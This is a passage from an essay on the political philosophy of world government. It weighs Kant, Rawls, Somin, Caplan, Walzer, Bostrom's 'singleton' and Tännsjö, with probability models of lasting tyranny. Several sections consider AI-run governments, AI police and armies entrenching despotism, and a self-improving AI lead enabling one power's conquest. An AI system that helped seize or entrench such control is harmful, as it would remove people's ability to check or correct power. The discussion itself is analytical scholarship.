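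Kleingeld calls this appeal to Kant a "theoretical short-cut" because it spares Rawls from discussing whether a world federation would be desirable. She thinks the reasons he borrows count only against a single dominant state. Rawls would need a new argument against a federation that peoples joined freely, and she accepts that his followers might find one.

She also doubts that Rawls's confederation could settle disputes. Kant thought that even good-natured people who love justice need a common judge, presumably because each sees a quarrel from their own side. Peoples should need one for the same reason. If the confederation could enforce its rulings, its members would lose much of their independence, and the confederation would begin to look like a federation. If it could not, some serious disputes might never end.

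If Fang is right, Rawls follows Kant more closely than Kleingeld allows, because Kant's warning about despotism would also apply to voluntary federations. That would not show that Kant or Rawls was right about world government. Fang aims to explain Kant's position rather than defend it in current debates, so Rawls would still need evidence that a modern world government would become despotic or break up.

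### If AI did the governing

Neither Kant nor these interpreters discuss rule by AI, so applying the argument to it is an extrapolation. AI affects each step of the argument differently, but overall it does not ease the concern about despotism.

The claim that law loses force with distance looks like the weakest part of Kant's argument. It was plausible when decrees travelled by horse or ship, but AI officials could apply a new rule in every town on Earth on the day it took effect. Fang accepts, without mentioning AI, that technology could solve the problem of governing a very large territory. An AI administration might also be able to protect everyone living there. It would then avoid the objection about size in *The Science of Right* and meet Kant's condition that a ruler must be able to protect the people it commands.

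However, a world state could enforce its decisions everywhere without having laws. MacAskill imagines a dominant power that uses an AI to interpret its constitution. Suppose this AI settled each case by working out what the founders would have wanted, and never published rules that people could know in advance. Its decisions would take effect everywhere, but nobody would live under public law in Kant's sense.

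Despotism could then arise without weak laws. A single AI system that both made and carried out the laws would be despotic by Kant's definition from the start, even if it never treated anyone badly. Dividing these tasks among copies of the same AI might not help. According to Fang, the two powers are separate only if the executive acts as an independent person and not as part of the legislature. Copies that share all their aims would probably not meet this condition. A human parliament with an AI executive would have a better claim to be a republic, as long as the AI could not change the laws or choose the lawmakers.

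AI could also prevent monarchies from improving in the way Kant expected. He thought that the fewer rulers a state had, the better its chances of gradual reform. Fang explains that monarchs can't govern alone, so they have to give their many officials general rules to follow. Those rules can slowly turn into real public law, even if they began as one person's wishes. A monarch with AI officials could give each of them separate instructions and change all the instructions overnight, and so would no longer need general rules.

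The prediction of eventual anarchy is also doubtful. An eighteenth-century despot who exhausted the population weakened the treasury and the army. If AI did nearly all the work and all the fighting, people could become poor, ignorant and resentful without endangering the government. Kleingeld says Kant expected the burdens of war to bring despotic states down from within, which would create openings for reform, as he believed had happened in France. A world state would have no foreign wars, and one run by AI might have no internal weakness of this kind. Rawls's "fragile empire" would also be more stable, because rebellious regions would have little chance against an AI army.

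AI might therefore remove both Kant's original reason for expecting despotism and the collapse that would have ended it. This would be a bad exchange if despotism could still arise in other ways. Preventing collapse also depends on the AI officials staying reliable. If a technical fault or a cyberattack disabled them everywhere at once, a population that had forgotten how to govern itself could face the anarchy that Kant predicted.

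The dangers that Fang describes don't depend on slow communication, and AI could make one of them worse. Kant thought that rivalry protected freedom because states needed the wealth that free people produce. A world state would have no rivals, and a state whose economy ran on AI would not need free people to make it rich. But separate states could also run their economies on AI. If they could compete by building more data centres, rivalry would give them less reason to leave their citizens free, which would weaken Kant's case for a divided world.

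AI might do more for public debate than Fang expects. Fang thinks technology won't cure political indifference, because people lack the motivation to take part, while governments have plenty of motivation to use new tools for control. But people are indifferent partly because they can't see how distant decisions affect them. An AI adviser could tell a farmer in Peru what a proposed world law on water would do to her land and translate her objections into every other language, though she would still be one voice among billions and have little more influence than before.

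Even a lively debate might not restrain a singleton. Kant proposes that a plan is unjust if announcing it would make it fail because everyone would resist. But he warns that a plan isn't just merely because its author can safely announce it, since anyone with decisive power has no need for secrecy. A singleton has that power by definition, so it could publish an unjust plan, listen to every objection and carry it out anyway.

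On Kleingeld's reading, AI makes less difference. A country that used a decisive lead to disarm the others and bring them into a union without bloodshed would still have taken away their right to decide for themselves. A treaty that every country joined freely, with AI to enforce it, would avoid this objection. It would also give Kant's league the enforcement it lacked, since he admitted that hostilities could break out again at any time. But Kant wanted a league that its members could dissolve whenever they liked, and reliable enforcement by AI might prevent that.

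A supporter of AI rule might answer that Kant's whole problem came from human nature. In an essay of 1784, he wrote that people need a master because they abuse their freedom, but that any master they find will be human and will need a master too. An AI might not have the same faults. But Kant also considered beings far above humans, in a note on equality in *Toward Perpetual Peace*. He imagines the most exalted being he can think of apart from God. If it does its duty in its position and he does his, he sees no reason why he should have only a duty to obey while it has the right to command.

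## The objection that a single world order has no exit, no rivals and no outside rescue

Kant thought that despots behaved better when they had neighbours to fear. Edward Gibbon had already argued this more fully in *Of the Constitution of the Roman Empire in the Age of the Antonines* (1776), a chapter of his history of Rome's decline. In a Europe of many states, he wrote, the example of other rulers, their criticism and the fear of enemies would restrain a tyrant. Anyone he persecuted could escape abroad, make a new fortune and complain freely. But the Roman Empire "filled the world", and under a single ruler it became "a safe and dreary prison" for his enemies. A fugitive who reached the frontier found only ocean, deserts, hostile tribes or dependent kings who would gladly send him back.

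Gibbon's complaint covers three things people would lose under a singleton. The first is exit, the chance to move somewhere the ruler doesn't control. The second is experimentation, in which separate states try different policies and learn from one another. The third is an external check, a power outside the order that can restrain it, defeat it or show its subjects an alternative. A singleton could partly replace exit and experimentation from within, but by definition it could not have an external check.

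### Exit as refuge and exit as pressure

The legal scholar Ilya Somin opposes world government even though he dislikes nationalism and wants nearly open borders. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he explains that he values migration too highly to want a government that almost nobody could escape.

Somin calls migration "foot voting", and he thinks it is in important ways a better method of political choice than the ballot box. One vote almost never changes the result of an election, so most people have little reason to learn about politics, and they don't. People who move to another country get the government they chose and suffer if they chose badly, so they have a strong reason to find out what each place is like. Somin expects voters in a world democracy to be even less well informed than voters are now. He asks how well Americans are likely to understand the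 problems of Africans or Chinese people, and vice versa.

He is right that migrants' choices are decisive, but migrants can choose only among the countries that will admit them. They also have to accept a country's wages, language and climate along with its laws. A nurse may move to Dubai for the salary without preferring its political system. Voters acting together can change the laws where they already live, which is what most people want.

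Exit gives a refuge to those who leave, even if nothing changes at home. It can also help those who stay, because a government that might lose workers and investors has a reason to treat them well. In a chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers this pressure one of the most visible reasons to preserve competition between governments.

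To find refuge, people need only one tolerable country that will take them in and a way to get there. Emigration puts pressure on a ruler only if many people can leave and the ruler would be worse off without them, which a ruler whose economy ran on AI might not be. Some rulers are glad to see dissidents go. Others want to keep their people and lock them in, as communist governments often did.

For many people, refuge may be the more important of the two. In *Migration and Self-Determination*, Somin writes that for much of the world's population, moving abroad is virtually the only hope of real political freedom. He mentions religious minorities, women in patriarchal societies and political dissidents. If freedom means non-domination, the possibility of refuge matters even to people who never leave, because a ruler has less power over someone who could. Without refuge, it is also harder to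 treat residence as a sign of consent.

### How many people can leave now

One reply is that most people already have little ability to emigrate. The International Organization for Migration's *World Migration Report 2026* estimates that there were 304 million international migrants in mid-2024, about 3.7% of the world's population. That share has grown slowly from 2.9% in 1990, according to the United Nations.

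Far more people would like to move. In *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low*, Ray and Pugliese report Gallup's polling results for 2025, based on interviews with over 144,000 adults in 140 countries. They found that 15% of adults worldwide, or about 900 million people, would move permanently to another country if they could. In sub-Saharan Africa, the figure was 33%. Some of these people would not go, and Ray and Pugliese warn that a wish to migrate is not the same as an intention. But many others have no legal way to move. IOM finds that opportunities to migrate have grown more for people in richer countries and remain limited for people in poorer ones.

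Even people in danger often can't get abroad. More than 120 million people were displaced at the end of 2024, most of them inside their own countries. The United Nations reports 36.9 million refugees and another 8.4 million asylum seekers.

There are also fewer free countries to flee to. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that 21% of the world's people live in countries it rates "Free", down from 46% two decades ago, so more people may need refuge.

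These figures weaken the objection but don't refute it. A farmer in Chad who can't get a visa to any country would lose an option she has mainly in theory. But tens of millions of refugees have fled across a border, and exiles can help people at home by publishing what a censor would suppress. Governments could also admit more people, as Somin wants, whereas under a singleton there would be no foreign country to admit them.

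### Moving between provinces of one ruler

A world government might even increase foot voting. National borders keep most would-be migrants where they are, and Somin concedes that a world state could open them. A Nigerian who preferred Portugal's laws could then move there without a visa, if Portugal still made some of its own laws. Somin doubts that a world state would open these borders, because many governments restrict movement within their own countries or let others restrict it. Caplan cites communist regimes that made it hard for peasants to move to the cities. Still, a world state that did open its internal borders would give hundreds of millions of people a choice they don't have now.

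That choice would answer the objection when a provincial government is at fault, because someone it mistreated could move to another province. More people could probably do this than can now move abroad. But moving would not protect anyone from the central government, whose police would be in every province. Gibbon quotes Cicero telling the exiled Marcellus to remember that, wherever he was, he was "equally within the power of the conqueror."

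The political philosopher Michael Walzer applies the same point to a world federation in his 1999 lecture *International Society*. In the United States, minorities mistreated by local authorities commonly appeal to the central government. If that fails, they can take their case to the United Nations or the World Court, or move to another country. Citizens of a global union would have neither option, so even a federation that protected minorities well would leave them without help whenever it failed.

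The loss also depends on how much the singleton decides. If it only stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, they could escape any other law by moving. If it also set taxes, censored the press and chose schoolbooks, they could escape very little. But in both cases, the singleton could take back whatever independence it had allowed the provinces.

Open internal borders would therefore put pressure on provincial governments and let people escape them, but would offer no escape from the ruler at the top. People who mainly fear their present government might reasonably accept that exchange, though those who already live in a free country would have much less to gain from it.

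### Competition and example

Caplan points out that having separate states also makes it easier to discover which policies work, because different approaches exist side by side. Somin adds that competition gives governments a motive to look for better policies, since a country that finds one can get ahead economically. His examples are Britain in the nineteenth century, the United States in the twentieth and, more recently, the fast-growing Asian Tiger economies.

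Political freedom can also spread by example. Somin thinks that the example of the West played an important role in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, and that the democratisation of Spain and Portugal probably helped inspire similar changes in Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s. Under a world government, reformers could still point to the past, but not to a neighbouring country that was doing better.

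Ending competition between states is a loss only where they compete by making life better for people, and they often compete in other ways, such as arms races. People also disagree about whether competition over tax rates is worth keeping. Somin criticises a plan by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, for a 15% minimum tax on multinational companies because it would reduce this competition. Supporters of the tax think the competition prevents governments from collecting a fair share from companies that can easily move their profits.

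A singleton could run its own experiments, and these could in some respects be better than comparisons between rival countries. When one country grows faster than another, economists may argue for decades about the cause because the two differ in so many ways. A world government could choose 200 districts at random, introduce a new school system in half of them, and compare the pupils ten years later. It would probably learn more about schools this way than we have learned from two centuries of rivalry between nations.

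But a ruler is unlikely to test alternatives to its own rule. China tried out markets in Shenzhen from 1980 before extending them elsewhere, and its leaders could see what markets had done across the border in Hong Kong. Hong Kong was useful partly because Beijing had not set it up and could not shut it down. A singleton could let a province try out its own laws, but it could hardly let the province try independence.

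The ruler might also never hear about its failures. According to Caplan, people in totalitarian states were afraid to pass on bad news because it sounded like disloyalty. He thinks this helps explain why Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI ruler that gathered its own information would depend less on frightened officials, but its subjects would have no foreign newspapers to check what it told them.

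The lack of rivals matters for Raz's view of authority as a service to the governed. People can judge that service more easily if they can see how others live under different rulers. If everyone on Earth has the same ruler, that ruler may govern well enough to have authority over them, but they will find it harder to know whether it does.

### Walzer's worry about uniformity

Even a world government that never oppressed anyone might destroy ways of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the homogeneity argument, credits it to Walzer and distinguishes it from the argument that world government would become a tyranny. In his lecture, Walzer arranges possible world orders by centralisation, from a single global state to complete anarchy, and judges them by how well they promote peace, fair distribution, cultural pluralism and individual freedom.

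Walzer expects a global state to be much like present states, only bigger. To last, it would need its citizens' loyalty, so it would have to express a political culture of its own. He doesn't see how it could do this and still accommodate anything like the present range of cultures and religions. Some of these survive only because they can keep themselves apart more than a world state could permit. He understands Kant's fear of despotism in the same way, as a danger less to individuals than to groups, which might be unable to pass on their way of life to their children.

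A looser federation would have a similar effect. People who felt oppressed would appeal to the federal courts, and over time every member would become a democracy. Walzer is a democrat, but he likes this outcome less than he thinks he should. He believes that democracy has to come from a political process within each community, and that this process must be able to produce other results too. He thinks outsiders should not interfere with those results unless they threaten people's lives or liberty.

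Somin opposes world government too, but he rejects an important part of Walzer's reasoning. In an earlier book, Walzer argued that cultures can stay distinct only if communities can close themselves to outsiders, and that otherwise people would become "radically deracinated", or cut off from their roots. Somin replies that thousands of ethnic and religious groups have no state of their own, yet many maintain a working culture. Cultures also change from within, sometimes very fast, as when many Western countries became more accepting of gay people within a generation.

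This reply is convincing, but it also helps defenders of a world state. A culture that can survive for centuries under someone else's government doesn't obviously need sovereignty. Walzer could answer that many stateless groups have suffered terribly, which is why they so often want states. In his lecture, he calls sovereign power a means of self-protection that is very dangerous to lack. His stronger argument is therefore about safety, since a group without power depends on the restraint of those who have it.

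Advanced AI also casts doubt on Walzer's assumption that a world state would need its people's loyalty. Governments need loyalty because soldiers can mutiny and taxpayers can cheat. A singleton with reliable AI police could let people worship and teach as they liked, even if they felt no attachment to it. It would have less reason to make everyone alike or to listen to their complaints.

### Could a singleton keep its own diversity?

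Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain "an internal ecology of different societies" to protect itself against stagnation and error. A superintelligent singleton could use evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variations and keep the most successful, to increase its internal diversity, but it would do so only if diversity served its goals.

This reply has a historical precedent. The Ottoman Empire allowed religious communities to run many of their own affairs under the millet system. Walzer says that such imperial arrangements have been the most stable form of toleration in history. The rulers found it useful to leave the groups alone, and the groups survived. But they did little to protect individuals or give them a share in government.

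Walzer also explains that this kind of diversity is insecure because the strong grant autonomy to the weak and can always cancel it. Bostrom suggests that a *good* singleton would protect diversity, but people would need that protection most if the singleton turned bad, and it would then have little reason to provide it. A constitution could forbid the centre to interfere, but federal constitutions have often failed to stop central power from growing, and an AI that enforced one more strictly would itself need to be reliable.

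Internal diversity is therefore a good answer to the charge that a singleton must be stagnant or uniform, since a singleton could preserve many languages and religions, thousands of policy experiments and some freedom to choose among them. Internal diversity is a much weaker answer to the charge that nobody could rescue people from the ruler.

### What limits a failed state

Bostrom lists several processes that now limit the damage when a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system:

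- Other states may overtake it.
- They may invade or intervene.
- Some of its people may leave.
- Technology and scientific knowledge may reach it from abroad.
- Its people may see more successful societies and demand reform or start a revolution.

None of these would operate if a singleton went bad. A central government could help a failing province in some of the same ways, such as by sending troops to stop a massacre or bringing in new technology. It might do so faster than foreign countries do now, which would be an advantage. But no outside power could help if the central government itself failed.

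Outside rescue is already unreliable. Walzer began his lecture with the failure of other countries to respond in time to the disaster in the former Yugoslavia. He prefers a world of many states, regional unions, international organisations and voluntary associations, because if one fails to act, another might. But he admits that nobody in particular has the duty to stop a genocide there, and that everyone may wait too long.

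Somin also fears that a tyrannical world government with the only nuclear weapons might destroy a rebellious city as a warning to others, because no other power could retaliate. He notes that Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Bashar Assad in Syria both used weapons of mass destruction against their own people, and says that fear of outside intervention restrains such rulers to some degree. But both men used the weapons despite the existence of other states, which shows how weak this restraint can be.

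### Caplan on how totalitarian regimes end

Caplan gives the most detailed account of what outside rivals do. His chapter is about totalitarian regimes, which try to control the whole of society and remake human behaviour by terror. He says such regimes killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The main ones didn't last long, and he asks whether this was inevitable or just luck.

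He denies that these regimes collapsed because their systems didn't work. Stalin and Mao were secure in power while millions of their subjects starved, and reform came later, when conditions were better. Military defeat ended the Nazi regime, but in the Soviet Union and China the decisive problem was succession. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Gorbachev began moderate reforms that got out of control. Deng Xiaoping, who came to power after Mao's death, largely dropped Maoist ideology from daily life and in effect privatised farming. The system changed because the new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it.

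Caplan thinks they lost faith mainly because they could compare their countries with freer ones. Senior officials were especially likely to see the outside world for themselves, and they found people there richer and happier. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But totalitarian societies are bad at innovation and need ideas from abroad. If an isolated regime stagnates long enough, other countries may become strong enough to remove it at little risk. A totalitarian state must therefore either expose its future leaders to foreign influence or fall behind.

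A world totalitarian state would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to visit, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it survive, because "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "Avoid all change that might threaten the regime." A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be fairly stable, because each would need only to keep up with other stagnant societies.

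Technology could solve the succession problem as well. Caplan thinks the real threat to the regime comes from secret sceptics inside the ruling party, so better surveillance of the public wouldn't make much difference. Brain scans or genetic tests might expose those sceptics, and drugs or genetic engineering might make the whole population more docile. Life extension could keep the same leader in power indefinitely. Caplan was writing in 2008 and didn't consider handing the succession to a loyal AI.

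This account is plausible, but it rests on few cases, as Caplan admits. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell so close together that he counts their collapse as a single observation. Rivals also had less effect in some cases than the account might suggest. Caplan believes Hitler could have remained dictator for life if he had been less aggressive, in which case the existence of freer countries would not have removed him. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 76 years, with a much richer and freer country next door.

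Rival states seem to be an even less reliable check on ordinary dictatorships, which want obedience but don't try to remake people. Caplan says these regimes have lasted well throughout history, partly because many of them give their people a reasonable standard of living and have less to fear from comparison with other countries. An external check therefore seems to work best against the very worst regimes. Losing it would be serious, but separate states have not been a reliable remedy for tyranny in general.

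### How likely is a lasting tyranny?

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He also says how this would change under different conditions:

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |
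| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to decide | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Political unification affects these estimates far more than genetic technology does. The risk is 250 times as high with a single world country as with as many countries as now. The figures also imply that Caplan gave unification at most about a 20% chance. If the number of countries could only fall to one or not fall at all, a 20% chance of one country would give a total risk of 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 5%. The implied chance would be lower if futures with fewer countries than today, but more than one, added to the risk.

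Caplan's estimates are informed guesses, and he presents them that way. He wrote in a post on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in an article on stable totalitarianism, puts the chance of such an outcome at below 1% over roughly the next century, but is also very unsure. Even if Caplan's 25% is right, a united world would probably avoid this outcome. Somin agrees that global totalitarianism is much less likely than not in the first century or two of a world government, but thinks even a small risk of something so terrible should make people hesitate.

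In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom raised a different objection, that a democratic world government might be the best protection against a totalitarian one. Without it, for example, a single country could use a breakthrough in AI to conquer the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications would prevent any country from keeping such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. He expected any world government to begin as a democracy, and he thought the danger was that it would later stop being democratic. The small gaps between AI developers in 2026 give his reply some support. But if AI begins to improve itself very quickly, a lead of a few months could be enough for conquest, and refusing to form a democratic singleton might then allow a worse one to form.

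A risk of future tyranny doesn't make a government illegitimate today. France's government doesn't lose its right to rule because a dictator might seize power there in 2300. The risk bears more directly on the decision to create a singleton, because the founders would be accepting it on behalf of many later generations who might be unable to undo that decision.

### How small yearly risks add up

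Somin illustrates the danger with a democratic world government that has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship in any given year. Over a century, the chance that it becomes one at some point is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Somin gives 37%, which is the chance that it remains a democracy throughout, so he understates the risk.

If the annual risk of dictatorship stays constant, lowering it only delays the problem. At 0.1% a year, the chance of dictatorship is about 10% over a century but 63% over a thousand years. If the risk instead starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth every year as democratic habits take hold, the total chance stays just under 10%, however long the government lasts. Somin doubts that a world government would start from a strong position, because most of the world's people have never lived in a stable democracy or have done so only briefly. He compares the average level of political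 development today to that of Germany in 1933 or Russia in 1917.

His calculation also leaves out recovery, though dictatorships end and democracies sometimes follow them. Let *p* be the yearly chance that a free world government becomes a tyranny, and *q* the yearly chance that a tyranny becomes free again. In the long run, changes in the two directions must balance, so if *T* is the share of time under tyranny, (1 − *T*) × *p* = *T* × *q*, which gives *T* = *p*/(*p* + *q*).

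If the yearly risk of falling into tyranny (*p*) is 1% and the yearly chance of escaping it (*q*) is 5%, a free period lasts 100 years on average and a tyranny lasts 20, so the world spends about 17% of its time under tyranny. If *p* stays the same but *q* is only 0.1%, a tyranny lasts 1,000 years on average and the share rises to about 91%. These numbers are illustrations, since nobody has observed a world government and the real probabilities would change over time.

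The formula helps explain the problem with having "all the eggs … in one basket", as Bostrom puts it. Imagine 200 equally large states, each with the same *p* and *q* as a single world government. On average, people would spend the same share of their lives under tyranny in both worlds. In the divided world, about 17% of states would be tyrannies at any moment, while in the united world, either everyone would live under tyranny or nobody would. Putting everyone under one government makes the worst case much worse, but it doesn't raise the average risk by itself. The average rises if the absence of neighbours makes recovery less likely, as Bostrom and Caplan expect.

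Technology could lower *p* as well as *q*. AI that entrenches a political order might protect a democracy from coups as effectively as it protects a dictator from rebellion. If both chances fall by the same proportion, the long-run share doesn't change, but the world takes far longer to reach it. The table shows how the chance of tyranny exactly 100 years after a world government begins depends on how it started.

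| Yearly chance of falling into tyranny (*p*) | Yearly chance of recovery (*q*) | Long-run share of time under tyranny | Chance of tyranny after 100 years if it begins free | Chance of tyranny after 100 years if it begins as a tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% | 61% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 17% | 8% | 62% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 17% | 1% | 95% |

The starting regime has almost no effect on which regime is in place after a century in the first row, but almost entirely determines it in the last. 80,000 Hours says new technology could also help resistance movements share information, which would raise *q*, and Caplan notes that photocopiers and fax machines once did this behind the Iron Curtain. But if AI mainly helps whoever is already in power, a democratic singleton may be much less likely to decay than Somin fears, while a tyrannical one would be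 much harder to remove. The founders' aims and the powers they gave the first government would then matter more than any reform their successors could attempt.

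## The case that law and safety require one world authority

Supporters of a world authority can accept that it might become a tyranny and still think a divided world is worse. Some argue that states without a common law cannot settle their disputes justly, however well they behave. Others argue that separate states may be unable to stop certain technologies from destroying them all. Any power strong enough to impose its will could satisfy the second argument, but only one that ruled by public law would satisfy the first.

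### Why neighbours need a common law

Kant feared a world despotism, but he also gave the best-known argument for a world state. He argues that people who live near one another without a government wrong each other by remaining without one, even if nobody attacks, because none of them has any security against the rest. Each may therefore demand that the others either join a common state or keep away.

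Ulas (2021), in *Institutionalising Kant's political philosophy*, follows the Kant scholar Arthur Ripstein in identifying three problems such people face. A farmer who fences a field stops everyone else from using it without giving them a say (unilateralism). Her neighbours may accept that she can own land but disagree in good faith about where her field ends (indeterminacy). And she has no duty to leave their fields alone unless she can be sure they will leave hers alone (assurance). A state solves all three problems. Its legislature makes property rules in everyone's name, its courts settle the boundaries, and its executive enforces the result.

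States seem to face the same problems with one another. A country claims territory and excludes foreigners who never agreed to the claim. India and China dispute their border. No country can safely disarm unless it knows its rivals will do the same. Kant concludes that the rights of states against one another remain provisional until they form a universal union.

Dante made part of this argument in the early fourteenth century. He wrote that when two rulers of equal rank quarrel, someone with wider authority must judge between them, and that only a universal monarch can be the final judge. Kant also wanted a final judge, but one who applied public laws that the peoples had given themselves.

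### Kant's league as a first step

In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant says that reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom and form a "state of peoples" that would eventually include everyone on Earth. But he says their understanding of international law leads states not to want this, so they reject in practice what is right in theory. He therefore recommends a "negative surrogate", a growing league of states that prevents war without ruling its members.

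Many readers think Kant is inconsistent here, because he wrote an essay against people who say that something is right in theory but useless in practice. Kleingeld replies that Kant is explaining how states should begin to leave the lawless condition, and that he never gives up the world republic as the goal. Kant also says that a state made up of many peoples would involve a contradiction. Kleingeld takes him to mean that it contradicts his subject, law between separate states, since no such law would exist if all states became one.

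Kleingeld also explains how a league without enforcement power could lead to a federation. The league would be a permanent congress where states brought their complaints for arbitration. With fewer wars, states could spend more on education and improve their constitutions. More of them would become republics, whose citizens bear the burdens of war and are less willing to start one. Peoples would gradually come to agree on the principles of law, until they were ready to join a federation voluntarily. Kant once thought this might take thousands of years.

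The writer Friedrich Gentz objected in 1800 that states keep a voluntary treaty only as long as none of them has both the will and the power to break it, so a league brings peace only where there would be peace anyway. Kleingeld answers that a permanent mediator can prevent some wars and shorten others, even if it often fails. This is a good answer if humanity can survive the failures. A league that prevented nine wars in ten would be very successful by historical standards, but that would not be enough if the tenth destroyed civilisation.

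### Are states like lawless individuals?

Thomas Hobbes, who gave the classic account of why individuals need a sovereign, didn't think states needed one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that lawlessness among states causes less misery than lawlessness among individuals, because states protect the work of their subjects. A farmer with no government may lose her harvest to anyone stronger, but in a well-run kingdom she can plant and sell her crops even if the kingdom has hostile neighbours. Hobbes also thought leagues between states were lawful, and profitable "for the time they last".

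Hobbes's comparison depends on how much damage a war does. Jean-Jacques Rousseau complained in the eighteenth century that people had formed states to prevent private wars, only to start national wars "a thousand times more terrible". The political scientist Daniel Deudney later argued that nuclear weapons make states as vulnerable as individuals in Hobbes's state of nature. Albert Einstein had already responded to this danger in 1946 by calling for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons. Deudney now rejects a world state and prefers a system in which states restrain one another through binding obligations. But if he is right about nuclear weapons, Hobbes's reason for being content with leagues has become much weaker.

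Katrin Flikschuh, whose argument Ulas sets out, thinks that no weapon could change a basic difference between states and individuals. People who submit to a state are still people, but a state is by nature a sovereign agent, which makes law for its members and is subject to nobody else's. If it submitted to a higher sovereign, it would give up what makes it a state. Flikschuh concludes that states should not join a world state even voluntarily, and should instead meet their obligations through a free league. This argument seems too strong, because it would imply that the thirteen American states did wrong when they formed a federal union.

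Ulas replies to Flikschuh by considering people whom no state protects. Kant held that a country may turn away a foreign visitor only if this will not destroy the visitor, and Ulas reads this as a modest right of asylum. Suppose a man reaches a country's border and says he will be killed if sent home. That country will decide whether he is right, although it is a party to the dispute and may not want him. He has the same complaint as the farmer's neighbours, since someone else decides his rights without any law common to both. Ulas argues that cases like this point towards a world government, even if disputes between states don't.

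The fact that states already have laws therefore weakens the argument from right but does not defeat it. Those laws give a people a good reason to refuse a union on a conqueror's terms, but they don't help anyone in a dispute with a foreign state.

### Cabrera, Wendt and Tännsjö

Modern advocates of a world state have added other premises. Cabrera (2017), in *Global Government Revisited*, starts from human rights. Falk (2017), in *Contribution to GTI Roundtable Global Government Revisited*, points out that the usual case rests instead on global goods such as preventing nuclear war. Cabrera observes that about 1.5 billion people lacked adequate food, shelter, health care or other necessities, and that the present system makes each state responsible for its own population, whatever it can afford. Some critics answer that people owe justice only to their fellow citizens, since they share duties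 only with them. Cabrera calls this circular because it assumes the borders he questions.

He doesn't think that better national governments would solve the problem, because states have three biases apart from plain self-interest:

- Leaders favour the voters or elites who keep them in power.
- States have a recognised duty to look after their own people, so a government that gave equal weight to foreigners might be failing in that duty.
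- Citizens judge their own country's conduct too kindly, even when they try to be fair.

The last of these is the most important for legitimacy, since it would remain even in a world of well-meaning democracies. It supports a neutral judge with binding powers more than it supports a singleton. Cabrera suggests dividing police and peacekeeping forces between global and regional bodies, and a world government organized that way might be unable to defeat every threat to its supremacy.

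In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), Wendt bases his argument on the desire for recognition. People and groups want others to acknowledge their independent standing, and they fight when others refuse. As weapons become more destructive and spread to weaker groups, powerful states find it harder to ignore these demands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Wendt thinks the struggle can end only when a single state has a monopoly on organised violence and recognises everyone. This state could leave culture, the economy and local politics alone, and might even let countries keep their armies, as long as it could make binding decisions about the use of force. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), Vaughn Shannon argues that the outcome is not inevitable because of human agency.

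A world state could be inevitable without being legitimate. But if Wendt's theory is right, a legitimate one is more likely, because an order that denied some people recognition would be unstable. Advanced AI could undermine this reasoning by giving one state a decisive military lead. The weak would then lose the power to disrupt the order, which had made the strong listen to them, and an unjust order could be as stable as a just one.

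The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö is the most willing to give up legitimacy for survival. In *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism* (2019), he argues that states face a tragedy of the commons, in which each does best if the others solve a shared problem without its help. Politicians who want to stay in power must try to get this result for their own voters. All states would gain from a treaty to stop global warming, but any of them might break it, so he thinks only laws that bind the whole world would solve the problem. He isn't persuaded by Kant's worry that laws weaken over large territories. A world government could leave most matters to smaller units, he says, but some problems can't be dealt with at any lower level.

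The same incentives also make it hard to create a world government, since no country wants to give up its army until it sees the others doing so. Tännsjö once hoped to overcome this through gradual disarmament and reform of the United Nations, but he now thinks there is too little time. As a last resort, he wants the members of the Security Council to seize power together, deal only with global warming, and allow no state to secede. States could no longer cheat because they would no longer be sovereign. In the abstract of a later seminar at the University of Oslo, he adds that existing national democracies could survive under such a government, but without their sovereignty.

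Tännsjö expects this despotism to become democratic. To get people to make sacrifices, it would have to convince them that everyone was sharing the burden fairly, and he thinks only democracy could do this. That is plausible for a government that needs billions of people to change how they live, but less so for one that could rely on AI workers and police. His plan also assumes that the members of the Security Council could trust one another during the coup, even though the coup is meant to solve the same kind of trust problem.

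### Four problems that a singleton could solve

The argument from danger doesn't require any particular theory of justice. In his 2005 paper, Bostrom lists four coordination problems that a world of many independent powers might be unable to solve. One is arms races, which could end in extinction, or could waste a great deal of money even if nobody uses the weapons.

A singleton could also prevent a wasteful race to colonise space. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts that without a singleton, competing colonists would burn up the resources they all want. If whoever arrives first can claim a star system, each group has a reason to spend more of its resources on getting there sooner. A singleton could remove that reason by dividing up the territory in advance.

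The third problem is extreme inequality. A state, an elite or one person might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. This might itself create a singleton, but Bostrom argues that one set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. That is a good reason to agree on institutions before anyone gains such a lead, but it doesn't justify a singleton created afterwards by whoever gains it.

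Finally, evolution might lead civilisation to a terrible outcome. Competition favours whatever reproduces and spreads fastest, which need not be anything people value. For example, digital minds that worked constantly and enjoyed nothing might gradually replace those that took time to play. A singleton could change which traits succeed, perhaps by taxing those it wanted to discourage or subsidising those worth keeping.

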